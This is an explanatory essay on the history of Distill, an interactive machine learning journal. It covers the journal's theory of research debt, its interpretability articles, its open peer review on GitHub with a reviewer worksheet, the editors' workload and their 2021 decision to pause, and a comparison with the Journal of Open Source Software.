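# Distill's open peer review and the journal's 2021 hiatus

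## What Distill was and why it was a journal

Distill was an online scientific journal of machine learning that ran from 2016 to 2021. It was edited by volunteers and free to read, and many of its articles were web pages built around interactive diagrams. Much of the early work on interpretability, the research into what happens inside a trained neural network, first appeared there. The editors stopped taking submissions in July 2021 and have not started again.

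Distill began informally, with a first article dated September 2016, half a year before the journal officially opened on March 20, 2017. The founding editors were Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, an AI research team at Google. Four posts announced the journal that day, all titled *Distill*: Carter and Olah (2017) wrote for Google's research blog, Nielsen (2017) for the startup investor Y Combinator, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) for OpenAI, and Mohamed and King (2017) for DeepMind. Michael Nielsen, Andrej Karpathy and Shakir Mohamed also joined the journal's steering committee. Carter and Olah described Distill as "an independent organization", a phrase that a critic later held against them.

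The journal was accompanied by a legally separate prize for clear explanations of machine learning in any venue. According to Distill's prize page, the awards would be $10,000 each, from a $125,000 endowment funded by Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 because it thought the work was important but "often not institutionally supported". The prize received 59 entries, several of them lecture series many hours long, and the editors had still not picked a winner when they published *Distill Update 2018* that August.

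### Research debt

Olah and Carter wanted Distill to ease a problem they called research debt. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay that Distill published two days after its launch, compares the problem to technical debt, which programmers take on when they write software quickly and leave a mess for later. The essay argues that researchers do much the same when they publish a result without working out how to explain it. Everyone who later needs the idea then has to do that work themselves. The essay calls the effort that goes into explaining and understanding "interpretive labor", and research debt builds up when that labor is missing.

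An author explains an idea once, but each reader has to work to understand it. More than 100,000 people read an average post on Olah's blog, so an improvement that saves each of them one second saves nearly 30 hours in total. If N researchers all need to follow one another's work, and each puts effort *a* into explaining their own ideas and effort *b* into understanding each colleague's, the total per person is roughly *a* + *b*N. Across the group, explaining takes about *a*N effort and understanding takes about *b*N², which is much larger in a large field. Past a certain size, nobody can keep up, so people retreat into narrower specialties and the field fragments. Putting more effort into explaining, so that understanding takes less, lets a field grow larger before that happens.

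Olah and Carter called the remedy distillation, and they saw it as more than polish. Explaining an idea well often means changing it, by finding a better notation, picture or abstraction, and that can take as much understanding as the original discovery. So a field cannot leave this work to non-experts or to a single textbook author.

Few researchers did this work. In the essay, Olah and Carter's preferred explanation was that plenty of people wanted to distill research but were held back, because the work had no career path, few role models and nowhere to learn it, and because colleagues did not see it as a real contribution. They also considered two unflattering explanations, that researchers like their work to look difficult and that they don't enjoy explaining. They set both aside, but on thin evidence, since they were relying on their own acquaintance with researchers.

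### The articles

The editors' favorite example of what they wanted was Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*. Momentum speeds up the training of a model by letting each adjustment carry over some of the previous ones. Specialists have a mathematical account of why it helps, as well as intuitions that they tend to share at a whiteboard and leave out of their papers. Goh turned the intuitions into an interactive diagram. While building it, he found gaps in his own understanding, which illustrates the claim that explaining is part of the research. Other early articles let readers experiment with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page, or feed examples to a neural network that had learned handwriting and watch its internal activity.

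Several later articles added notebooks, pages of code that run in the browser. A reader could open the notebook behind a diagram, reproduce the diagram with no setup, and change the code to run a small new experiment within minutes. In its 2018 update, *Distill* called this "active reproducibility", meaning that repeating the work was convenient as well as possible. By then, over 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles concerned. That is a small fraction, but 6,000 people is a lot by the standards of academic publishing to explore the code behind a handful of papers. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (2026) credits *Distill* with pioneering interactive visualizations inside scientific papers.

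None of this was quick to make. On Distill's submission page the editors warned that an article often took its authors more than 100 hours. The same page sets out four kinds of work that they would consider:

- **Research:** new results of significant interest to the field.
- **Exposition:** articles that explain, review or synthesize existing research, including tutorials and primers.
- **Commentary:** occasional non-technical essays, on anything from public policy to how science works. *Research Debt* was one.
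- **Resources and artifacts:** datasets, tools and stranger things.

Most journals publish new results, and many publish reviews. Distill was unusual in giving tutorials the same standing as new results, and its editors said they were especially interested in "explorable explanations", which readers can play with.

### The theory behind the journal

The founders made Distill a journal so that interactive articles would earn academic credit. They didn't need a journal to publish such articles, which anyone can put on a website, or to reach readers, since Olah already had a large audience.

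Carter and Olah made Distill a journal because researchers advance their careers largely by publishing papers. In the launch post, they pointed out that machine learning had plenty of journals and conferences but none devoted to explanation, and that the existing ones published in static formats that could not carry interactive work. An excellent interactive explanation therefore did not count as a "real academic contribution", and its author went without the support that comes with one, so some people wrote a conventional paper to stand in for what they had made. On the journal's overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the founders called these "proxy papers" and complained that they multiplied the effort and divided readers' attention.

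A journal could supply the missing credit if it looked like any other journal to a hiring committee or a citation index. Distill therefore had an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and gave each article a DOI, a permanent identifier that other papers can cite. It registered with CrossRef, the body that keeps track of DOIs, and its articles appeared in Google Scholar, which Nielsen expected would help authors get academic credit. Articles also went through peer review, in which other researchers assessed them before the journal accepted them, using a published worksheet in Distill's later years. The editors rejected anything substantially similar to a paper formally published elsewhere, and they worried that people would mistake a Distill article for the blog post accompanying a "real" paper.

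The founders expected that offering credit would let people who wanted to do this work justify the time, leading to more explanations, more interactive articles and less research debt. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the editors gave up this theory and described the journal as having been an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing.

A second, more practical reason was that readers tend to credit a blog's owner for work posted there, even when several people from different institutions wrote it together. Distill offered neutral ground, with all the authors and their affiliations listed at the top as in an ordinary paper.

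### Interpretability in Distill

Distill published articles on machine learning in general, including Gaussian processes, Bayesian optimization and speech recognition. But interpretability suited it unusually well because much of the evidence consists of pictures, and a reader needs to look through many of them.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method for finding out what a single neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. One starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make the chosen neuron fire more strongly. On its own, this tends to produce fine patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Much of the article covers remedies, such as shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step so that fragile patterns die out. The pictures then become recognizable as fur, curves or balls. Some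 neurons still responded to odd mixtures, such as cats, foxes and cars, and the article treats this as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong unit to study.

Knowing what a neuron responds to does not explain how the network uses that neuron. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined pictures of what neurons respond to with attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to its answer. For a photograph of a dog, their interface could show that a detector for floppy ears had fired and how far that had pushed the network toward "Labrador retriever". The authors called these interfaces speculative and doubted that any existing attribution method was quite right. In a companion post of the same name, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) released the notebooks and Lucid, a software library for making these pictures, so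 others could try the techniques on their own networks.

Both articles looked at one neuron or one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped a network's activity across many images. They ran a million images through the network, recorded its internal activity at one random spot in each, and arranged the recordings on a plane so that similar ones sat close together. Then they divided the plane into a grid, averaged the recordings in each cell and drew a picture of each average. Animal heads gather in one region of the map, and shorelines and printed text in others. The map can also expose mistakes that someone could exploit. It helped explain why adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

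The Circuits thread, which opened in March 2020, was the most ambitious of these projects. A thread was Distill's experimental format for short articles on one subject with invited commentary. The plan, according to Distill's page for the thread, was to try to understand InceptionV1, an image network with around 10,000 neurons, neuron by neuron. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they labeled speculative: that networks are made of features a person can understand, that the connections between features form "circuits" a person can also understand, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They offered seven lines of evidence that one family of neurons detects curves. For the most striking, they set the connection weights by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and got an artificial curve detector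 that behaved much like the original.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the first public use of the field's name, "mechanistic interpretability", to the Circuits thread and credit Olah with the term. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write that the feature visualization studies and Circuits laid its foundation. Neither work treats Distill as the start of this research. People had been examining the insides of neural networks since the 1980s, and Saphra and Wiegreffe stress that language model researchers were pursuing similar aims at the same time, with little contact between the two groups.

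Olah was an author of all four of these projects and Carter of three, so the journal's best-known work on interpretability came largely from its own editors.

### Early figures and an early critic

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers. Its update that month reported over a million unique readers, more than 2.9 million page views and an average of 23 citations per paper on Google Scholar. The editors calculated that this average would put Distill in the top 2% of journals in Journal Citation Reports, a standard index, but called the comparison "somewhat unfair" because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers with impact. They were right, since one or two highly cited papers among 12 can greatly raise the average. The readership figure is more impressive, and it measures something different from academic credit.

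Two months earlier, some 15 months after its launch, the journal had received its most hostile criticism. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive and founder of the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, asked in the blog's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher?* (2018) whether Distill was independent. Of the 26 authors he counted across its first ten articles, 21 worked for Google and 12 were editors of the journal. Google owned the web domain. He found no record of Distill as a separate legal entity, and the editors had not answered his email. He wrote that he was tempted to dismiss it as a "corporate vanity journal", although he found its practice of reviewing papers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, intriguing. He advised Distill to leave Google and acquire an editorial board and a layer of management.

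Anderson's count of 12 editors needs correcting because he counted bylines instead of people. Six of the bylines are Olah's, five are Carter's, and one belongs to Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after his paper came out. Distill's list of articles shows that 15 different people wrote those ten articles, and three of them were editors by the time Anderson wrote. Counting by article still reflects poorly on the journal, because Olah, Carter or both wrote or co-wrote seven of the ten.

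Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, answered Anderson on his own site. He described The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and thought its real difficulty was that people already took Distill seriously without the board or the management. In his view, scholarly publications were the ones that needed to adapt. That is a reasonable reply to Anderson's advice, and the readership figures support it, but it doesn't address the issue of editors publishing in their own journal. The editors conceded in the August update that they had "a lot of potential conflicts of interest" to navigate, which they attributed to the community being small and expected to ease as the editorial team grew.

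## The reviewer worksheet and review through GitHub

Distill's main safeguard against favoritism was peer review that outsiders could partly check. The editors published the form reviewers used to score articles, so readers could see what the journal was looking for. They also released the reviews of every article they published.

### The worksheet

Distill's Reviewer Worksheet has three parts and eleven scores, each from 1 to 5. The editors froze it at version 0.3 after taking comments from the community. They also meant it for authors, who could score their own drafts before submitting them.

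The first part, "Advancing the Dialogue", begins with an unscored question about what type of contribution the article makes. A reviewer can answer with new results, a better or different explanation, progress on concepts, a new interface or "tool for thought", or social impact, all of which count as important research contributions. Reviewers for most journals would recommend rejecting a paper if they found nothing new in it, but a Distill reviewer could write "explanation" and continue the review. The reviewer then scores how significant the contribution is for an article of that length, so a short piece that makes one small but valuable point can do as well as a long one.

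"Outstanding Communication" has five scores: structure, writing style, the style of the diagrams and interfaces, the impact of the diagrams and interfaces, and readability given the difficulty of the topic. An attractive chart that adds nothing to the reader's understanding would score well on style and badly on impact. Impact also covers new abstractions, better notation and analogies, so an article with few pictures can still score highly on it. For style, the worksheet refers reviewers to a Distill style guide that was still "forthcoming", so they had to rely on their own taste.

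The third part, "Scientific Correctness & Integrity", also has five scores:

- how well the evidence supports the claims, including whether the authors designed the experiments well and interpreted them fairly;
- how critically the article evaluates its own limitations, and how easily a lay person would understand them;
- how easy it would be to replicate the results or show that they are false;
- whether the article cites relevant work;
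- whether, all things considered, it shows intellectual honesty and "scientific hygiene".

Conjecture is welcome if the authors present it as conjecture. The worksheet has as many scores for communication as for correctness. This is unusual because reviewers of scientific papers ordinarily treat clear writing as one criterion among several.

The worksheet has no weights, total or pass mark, no box for recommending acceptance or rejection, and no description of what separates a 3 from a 4, so all of that was up to the editor.

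An invented example shows how much room this left. Suppose that someone submits a short interactive tutorial on dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons so that a network does not lean too heavily on any one of them. The tutorial has no new results. Near the end, the author claims that the same explanation holds for networks thousands of times larger, on the strength of one small experiment. A reviewer might score it like this:

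| Question | Invented score | Invented reason |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | 4 | Many people use dropout without understanding it |
| Structure | 5 | One idea, in a sensible order |
| Writing style | 4 | Some needless jargon |
| Diagram style | 5 | Clean and consistent |
| Diagram impact | 4 | A slider makes the effect visible |
| Readability | 4 | Hard only where the topic is hard |
| Support for claims | 2 | One small experiment behind a broad claim |
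| Limitations | 2 | No mention of the experiment's size |
| Replication | 5 | Code behind every diagram |
| Citation | 4 | One important paper missing |
| Honesty and hygiene | 3 | Careful except for the broad claim |

The scores add up to 42 out of 55, an average of 3.8. An editor might well accept the tutorial on that average, but not if they required at least a 3 on every question.

Adding up the scores does not fit the rest of Distill's policy very well. Significance would make up only one eleventh of the total, yet the first part of the worksheet begins with the point that good communication cannot make an article worth more than its content. Distill also listed advancing the dialogue, outstanding communication and scientific integrity as separate standards on its submission page, and said every article must do the first. If an article has to meet all three, excellent diagrams can't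 make up for an unsupported claim, and the editor should send the tutorial back.

The author could raise the two lowest scores without any new research by labeling the broad claim as conjecture and adding a sentence about the size of the experiment. Used this way, the worksheet is mostly a list of things to fix, and reviewers could explain what they wanted in the comment boxes after the second and third parts.

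### From submission to publication

GitHub keeps each project in a repository, a folder that preserves every past version of its files. Programmers report bugs on numbered discussion pages called issues and propose changes through pull requests, which the project's owner can accept or decline. Distill used the same tools to review and edit articles.

An author built the article as a web page, put it in a repository that could stay private, gave Distill's reviewers access and emailed the editors. According to the 2018 update, Distill's software automatically built the current draft and put it at a password-protected address. Authors could share the address with colleagues for early comments, and everyone would see the latest version. Under the more formal process they adopted in 2018, the editors considered only complete articles and judged them as they stood.

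An editor first decided whether the article looked like a fit, which took about one to four weeks and saved everyone effort if it didn't. If the article was promising, the editor then recruited outside reviewers with the perspectives it needed. This stage took about one to three months. Together, the two stages took about five weeks to four months, although the editors warned that the time depended heavily on how quickly authors responded.

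There is little evidence of how long review took in practice. The repository for *Feature Visualization* dates from September 13, 2017, eight weeks before the article came out, which is well within that range. In *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, a blog post about publishing an article in Distill, Greydanus (2020) advised authors to allow about twice as long as for a conference paper, both for the writing and for the review. He still recommended the experience, saying that the editors had high standards and had spent a lot of time teaching him. In the July 2021 hiatus post, the editors wrote that Distill's review had become "much slower and more similar to a typical journal", so the published timings were probably optimistic by then.

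The acknowledgments in Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) show some of what review caught and missed. The article had two outside reviewers, one of whom found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript. The reviewers had clearly read the mathematics carefully, but they missed an off-by-one error in an equation, which a reader, Osemwaro Pedro, noticed after publication. Another reader, Dan Schmidt, corrected typographical and grammatical mistakes throughout the article.

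The third official stage of Distill's review process was post-publication review, in which readers criticize and correct an article after it appears. It had no end date. Readers could open an issue or send a pull request on GitHub, and moderators oversaw the discussion. Authors had a good reason to respond, because Distill could display a significant unaddressed issue in the margin of the article, where people who never looked at GitHub would see it.

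Most of the examples the editors gave in 2018 were modest: corrected typos, more thorough editing passes and some discussions with authors. But the repositories outlasted the journal's active years. The *Feature Visualization* repository was changed as late as March 2023, 20 months into the hiatus, and a listing shows 11 open issues.

### What readers could and could not see

When Distill published an article, it made the repository containing the reviews public and moved it to Distill's own GitHub organization for preservation. Before publication, the public could read the reviews only if the author had chosen to work in a public repository. If Distill rejected the article, the author decided whether to share the reviews.

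Distill published its reviews but did not require reviewers to give their names. Matt Hoffman signed his review of *Why Momentum Really Works*, but the reviewer who found the two errors is known only as Reviewer B. All three reviewers of *Feature Visualization* were anonymous. David Bau signed his review of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, but the other two reviewers did not sign theirs. In this small sample of three articles, two of the eight reviews were signed. Distill did name the acting editors, outsiders who stood in when its own editors had a conflict of interest. Ian Goodfellow was the acting editor for *Feature Visualization*, and Phillip Isola was the acting editor for the activation atlases article.

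Distill keeps an unusually full record of a published article, whereas a conventional journal normally prints little beyond the final text. The editors pointed out in the 2018 update that readers can step through the early development of Goh's article, read the exchanges between author and reviewers, and see each change since publication. Someone who doubts a claim can check whether a reviewer doubted it too, and how the author responded. Young researchers, who seldom get to read other people's reviews, can also learn how a rough draft becomes a good article.

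The GitHub record leaves out the rejections. Distill's editors wrote on the submission page that their standards forced them to reject many articles, including good ones that other venues might publish. The reviews of those articles stayed private unless the authors chose to release them, as did the editors' reasons for rejecting some without outside review. Some conversations also took place before there was a repository to record them, because the editors asked anyone planning a commentary, a dataset or a tool to email them first.

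Readers therefore cannot work out Distill's acceptance rate from the repositories. They also cannot infer the pass mark, which the worksheet omits, because they would need the scores of both accepted and rejected articles.

The same gap makes it hard to settle the complaint that Distill favored its own editors. The public reviews are good evidence about the quality of what Distill published, and anyone can read the reviews of an editor's article to judge whether the reviewers were tough. But favoritism would mean accepting an editor's article while rejecting a similar one by an outsider. Readers can't see the rejected article, so the reviews are weak evidence about whether Distill chose fairly.

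### The Circuits thread

Full review took months, which did not suit small, early findings. In 2018 the editors already worried that their expectations encouraged authors to hold back results until they were highly mature. The Circuits thread, which opened in March 2020 with an essay by Olah and colleagues, was an attempt to publish sooner.

Distill asked for articles with a narrow scope for machine learning papers, such as a single circuit or a small family of neurons. It also asked for commentary from experts in neighboring fields. Authors organized the work in an open Slack channel, where newcomers could ask for a small project. The editors compared the format to a mix of a workshop, an essay collection and a Twitter thread. They thought it might be great or terrible, and planned to try two threads before deciding.

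The thread also selected articles differently. Anyone could suggest one in the Slack channel, and the people who had already written for the thread decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed among themselves, so an article they all liked could join the thread without an outsider's approval. This was quick, and the people deciding knew the subject best. But they were also the most committed to the approach, and they included Olah and Carter, the journal's founders.

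The invited commentary was supposed to supply outside criticism, which was important because the thread rested on claims that its own authors called speculative. But Distill found it easier to get articles from enthusiasts than criticism from others. The thread's page lists nine articles and no separate commentaries, above a note that readers should expect "critical comments from experts".

### A public discussion of one paper

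Distill had more success with criticism in 2019, when it organized a debate about a paper it had not published. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues released *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* on May 6. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. Many researchers regarded vulnerability to these inputs as a defect that better training would remove.

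Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering images so that a network classified, for example, a dog as a cat, and then labeling those images "cat". To a person, these pictures look mislabeled. A new network trained only on them still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures, so the alterations must have contained real information that networks can use to recognize cats. The paper used the term "non-robust features" for such patterns, which help to predict the right answer but which people cannot perceive and a small change can flip.

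The paper drew a lot of attention, and researchers wondered whether the results would replicate, since even careful people in this field can fool themselves by testing against an attack that is too weak. Distill invited comments from some researchers already working on the results and from other experts. Three months after the paper came out, it published six of the comments, with replies, in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The idea came from Ferenc Huszár, who discussed papers on his own blog. The editors preferred an organized forum to scattered blog posts because it would encourage more people to take part and let everyone respond before the final version was published.

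Several commenters ran their own experiments. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both skeptical at first, each rebuilt the central experiment from scratch and got the same result. Goh also tested a rival explanation, that the alterations had added some ordinary features of the kind people can see. He found that this contributed a little to the result in one version of the experiment, but found no evidence of it in a second version designed partly to rule it out. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn something useful from another network's ordinary mistakes, so the effect was not limited to adversarial examples.

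The most pointed comment was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about real images, so these examples, at least, were just defects. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that such cases exist and wrote that they had never meant to deny it. Their claim was that fixing the defects would not be enough, because networks would still rely on non-robust features. They also denied having meant that the training data alone was to blame, and promised to add both clarifications to the paper. The first was a considerable concession, because the paper's title includes "Not Bugs" and would have misled anyone who read only the title.

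*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* also went through conventional review at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In a one-paragraph meta-review, NeurIPS (2019) reported that the reviewers agreed early on the paper's merits and originality, and urged the authors to make the changes they had promised. The meta-review's brevity proves little, since it only summarizes longer reviews. But it was written to support a decision, whereas Distill had no decision to make and could let the participants argue about what the results meant.

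Some of Distill's commenters spent weeks on the work. In the hiatus post, the editors concluded that reviewers will put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when they think a paper matters and expect others to treat their review as a scientific contribution. The discussion supports this, since every comment was an article that other researchers could cite under its author's name. The conditions were also favorable, because the paper was already famous, its authors had released their code, models and data, and the editors had picked some commenters because they were already studying the results. Few journal submissions have those advantages, and the editors suggested that intensive review would do the most good for important or controversial papers.

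## The editors' workload and the decision to stop

Besides recruiting reviewers and deciding what to accept, Distill's editors helped authors design diagrams, improve their writing and work out how to present their ideas. They did all of this unpaid, on top of their regular research jobs. They called this help mentorship and offered it because they knew from the start that most researchers lacked some of the skills a Distill article needed, especially in design.

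### The hours

Distill's editors wrote in the 2018 update that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. In the hiatus post three years later, they recalled often spending 50 hours or more on early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. Authors often put in more than 100 hours. Olah wrote on his blog, colah (2017), that most of his own articles had taken 50 to 200 hours, and that he felt he had to match their quality with every post.

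If the editors mentored all 12 papers published by August 2018 at the rate in Distill's update, they gave 240 to 960 unpaid hours, or six to 24 forty-hour weeks. The true figure could be lower, because Olah, Carter or both wrote or co-wrote at least seven of the 12, and the time an editor spends on his own article is not mentorship. Without those seven, the range falls to 100 to 400 hours. The figure could also be higher, because according to the update, editors often spent tens of hours on each submitted article, and they rejected many submissions. They also had to screen articles, find reviewers and judge the entries for the Distill Prize.

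Even 960 hours, spread over the nearly two years since the first article, is only about a quarter of one full-time job, but editing Distill was nobody's job. An editor could spend 80 hours, or two working weeks, on an article and then have to reject it.

### The 2018 reform

By August 2018 the editors described themselves as "severely over-capacity", and some authors had been through a slow and indecisive review. The editors therefore dropped the mentorship policy and began judging articles as they stood. In principle, an author with weak diagrams could no longer count on an editor to help redraw them.

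The editors also changed how they handled conflicts of interest. They had been finding acting editors through the steering committee and had relied heavily on one member, Ian Goodfellow. Under the new rules on Distill's submission page, they chose as acting editor a researcher in the relevant field who was at arm's length from the authors. They recorded the choice in the review log and made the name public if they published the article. Editors could not take part in reviewing their own articles and had to disclose any earlier relationship with an author. These rules were a real safeguard, although an editor's colleagues still chose the person who would judge the editor's work.

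The third part of the plan was to recruit more editors, beginning with Arvind Satyanarayan. The editors wanted people "deeply aligned" with the journal's unusual values, but few researchers cared about both machine learning and this style of explanation. The editors came to think that focusing on machine learning made the shortage worse, so they were willing to expand slowly into other disciplines, with two editors sharing each new field. The submission page still describes Distill as a machine learning journal.

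The reform reduced the editors' workload, but they wrote in the hiatus post that every article still took significant work, even though they had generally cut back on mentoring. The teaching Greydanus described in January 2020 suggests that some mentoring continued, although he may have submitted his article before the reform, in which case the old policy would have applied by default. He later helped draft the hiatus post.

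Much of this probably happened because the reform ended the editors' formal offer of help but kept the standard that made help necessary. When a promising article arrived with poor diagrams, an editor could reject it, publish it below the journal's standard, or help unofficially. The editors admitted they had trouble setting limits on what they owed authors.

### The argument for stopping

Olah, Greydanus, Nick Cammarata and Janelle Tam drafted the hiatus post, which the editorial team published on July 2, 2021. They stopped because they were burned out and no longer believed that Distill should be a journal.

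The founders had expected a journal to win academic credit for interactive articles. By 2021 the editors thought it had made little difference. They wrote that more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while more conservative ones were still not persuaded by Distill. They offered no survey or hiring data, so this is best read as their impression after four years of trying. Their account also leaves out institutions in between, which might respect a journal listed in the right index.

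They also concluded that the main obstacle for authors was the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required, rather than a lack of venues. In an outside retrospective, *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) similarly wrote that each piece needed a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. But she also argued that academics are too busy for work that does not advance their careers, which makes lack of credit part of the explanation. The two explanations are hard to separate, since authors can find 100 hours more easily when their employer values the result. The editors' position therefore depends on their first claim, because a journal that could have changed what employers valued could also have made the effort more worthwhile.

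The editors still thought Distill had done a lot of good. They credited its mentorship, its free article template, the encouragement and community it gave authors, and the excellent articles by people involved. None of these requires accepting or rejecting papers, and the editors thought being a journal made some of them harder.

Mentorship was the clearest case. A good mentor gets involved early, shares the author's interests and takes on only as many people as they can help. A journal editor gets whatever people submit, often after the article's foundations are set and it is too late for the most useful advice. The editor then has to both champion the author and decide whether to publish the article, which the editors found hard for both editor and author. In the 2018 update, they had called these "paralyzing dual roles".

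Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered co-authorship. This would have been a fair reward for tens of hours of work, but it would have disqualified the editor from deciding whether to publish the article. Handing the decision to a colleague resolved the conflict of interest but still left Distill open to criticism, because critics already complained that it published too many articles by its own editors.

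Distill's editors defended those articles in the post. Few people enjoyed this kind of work, so many of those who did became editors, and the journal had recruited some editors from among its authors. To avoid looking corrupt, the team had held back several editors' articles that it thought readers would value. The editors also suggested that for every critic there were many satisfied readers. That may be true, but readers can enjoy an article without knowing whether the journal treated outsiders fairly. The stronger point is that self-publishing removes the problem, since nobody expects a personal website to be an impartial judge.

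Self-publishing on a personal blog could bring back another problem, because readers may credit the blog's owner for joint work. As a way to avoid this, the editors pointed to the researcher David Ha and his collaborators, who had used Distill's template to put articles on separate websites that belonged to no single author or institution.

Finally, the editors argued that Distill could do harm if they kept running it while tired. Authors were waiting longer, and the editors had become unsure that their review was worth the delay. Distill's existence might be keeping other people from starting something better. Researchers also kept citing Distill as a model for machine learning journals, although its editors had found the model unsustainable even with few articles and very committed volunteers.

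### Doubts about peer review

The editors also had doubts about journal-led peer review in general. They acknowledged that it can catch errors, save readers time, give junior researchers feedback and, when authors and reviewers are anonymous to each other, make judgments fairer. But they questioned whether it did these things well enough to justify the work. They thought that for every paper that could seriously mislead the public, such as one about COVID, thousands were read mainly by the few specialists a journal would ask to review them. They preferred to concentrate on important and controversial papers, having seen reviewers work much harder on Distill's discussion articles.

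They also compared formal review with the comments authors get from colleagues before publishing. In a journal, the author has the most at stake but little control, while the editor and the overworked reviewers have less reason to hurry. An author who asks colleagues for comments can organize the process quickly, and the colleagues can focus on helping because they don't have to decide whether to accept the paper.

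Informal review can be faster, but it works best for people with knowledgeable colleagues. A student at a small university may know nobody who can check a proof or criticize an experiment. The editors recognized this problem and suspected that journals did not solve it very well either, though they had no specific replacement. Distill's own record is somewhat better than their doubts suggest, since a reviewer found two non-trivial errors in Goh's article on momentum.

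### Burnout and the worksheet

Several of Distill's volunteers had burned out, which led the editors to think the journal's structure was partly responsible. They named two risk factors. The first was conflicting goals, such as mentoring authors while having to reject them, or wanting to write beautiful articles while running an independent venue. The second was unachievable goals. The editors had set extremely high standards and put in hours that readers never saw, yet they constantly felt they were falling short.

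They did not blame the worksheet or GitHub. In 2018 they had listed GitHub among the things that worked well.

The worksheet may still be connected to the problem, though this is an inference and the editors never made the link themselves. Five of the eleven scores on Distill's worksheet concern communication, including two for diagrams and interfaces. Authors are used to fixing a badly supported claim by running another experiment or weakening the claim, but they may not have the skills to improve a diagram that scores low. If the editors want to publish the article but not as it is, someone else has to help, and at Distill that was usually an editor.

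The heaviest mentoring went into early articles, before the editors adopted the form, so the form can't have caused it. The form put into writing a standard the editors already held. The work probably came from the decision to demand outstanding communication from people who had mostly never learned how to produce it.

### The Journal of Open Source Software

The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) is a useful comparison. It opened in May 2016, four months before Distill's first article. Like Distill, it relies on volunteer editors, reviews papers in GitHub issues and tries to win academic credit for neglected work, in this case research software. If reviewing on GitHub or working unpaid were enough to exhaust editors, JOSS's editors should have struggled at least as much as Distill's.

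JOSS is still running, on a far larger scale than Distill. In an advertisement for a new editor-in-chief, JOSS (2026) reported more than 3,500 published articles, over 100 editors and about 500 submissions in or awaiting review. Its *Call for editors* (2025) gave a rate of 40 to 45 papers a month, so it publishes more in a typical fortnight than Distill did in its first two years. Diehl, Soneson and colleagues (2025), in *The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)*, put the cost of running JOSS at only around $5 per paper for the 401 papers of 2023.

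An editor's job at JOSS is very different. According to *Editor Onboarding*, JOSS's guide for new editors, an editor handles 8 to 12 submissions a year and leaves the reviewing to at least two reviewers. Finding those reviewers is one of the slower parts of the process. The editor then "lurks" on the conversation between reviewers and author, in the words of JOSS's *Editorial Guide*, and steps in when needed. A bot handles much of the routine work, such as setting up the review and checking references.

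JOSS asks editors to check on each paper about twice a week, for a few minutes at a time. If each visit takes five minutes and a review lasts three months, that comes to a little over two hours per paper, plus the time spent finding reviewers and making final checks. At Distill's rate of 20 to 80 hours per paper, the same 8 to 12 papers would take 160 to 960 hours a year.

JOSS also expects much less of its authors' writing. Its papers are short descriptions of software that already exists, and according to *About the Journal of Open Source Software*, preparing one should take no more than an hour if the software is well documented. Authors still get detailed help improving their software, but it comes from reviewers, so the editor doesn't have to provide it and then judge the result.

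JOSS has also had trouble with workload. It stopped taking submissions on March 12, 2020, to protect its volunteers in the early weeks of the COVID pandemic. In *Reopening JOSS*, Smith (2020) announced that submissions would resume on May 20, with at most five papers sent out for review each week and six weeks for each review instead of two. JOSS published 37 papers from its backlog during the ten-week pause.

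More recently the pressure has come from AI, which can produce in hours software that once took months. Smith (2026), in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future*, set out stricter criteria, including at least six months of public development, and apologized to authors whose papers were in scope when they joined the queue but no longer were. JOSS can reject papers that don't meet these criteria before it looks for reviewers.

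In the most recent account of JOSS's staffing, *JOSS's 2026 Updated Commitment to the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure*, Katz and Smith (2026) reported "no shortage of volunteer reviewers or editors", but said that JOSS depended on a small number of people at the top. The editor-in-chief's job can take up to a day a week, and the first change of editor-in-chief in ten years has exposed problems with how JOSS defined the role. Arfon Smith, the journal's founder, is stepping down as editor-in-chief but will remain an editor and continue to lead the technical side.

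JOSS's experience therefore supports the Distill editors' diagnosis. Volunteers can run a journal on GitHub for a decade if each paper needs only a few hours of an editor's time and many editors share the work. The comparison is imperfect because many more people write research software than make interactive explanations, and most of the effort behind a JOSS paper goes into the software before submission. Distill could have copied the bot and the lighter editing, but would then have had to accept plainer articles or wait for the few authors who needed no help.

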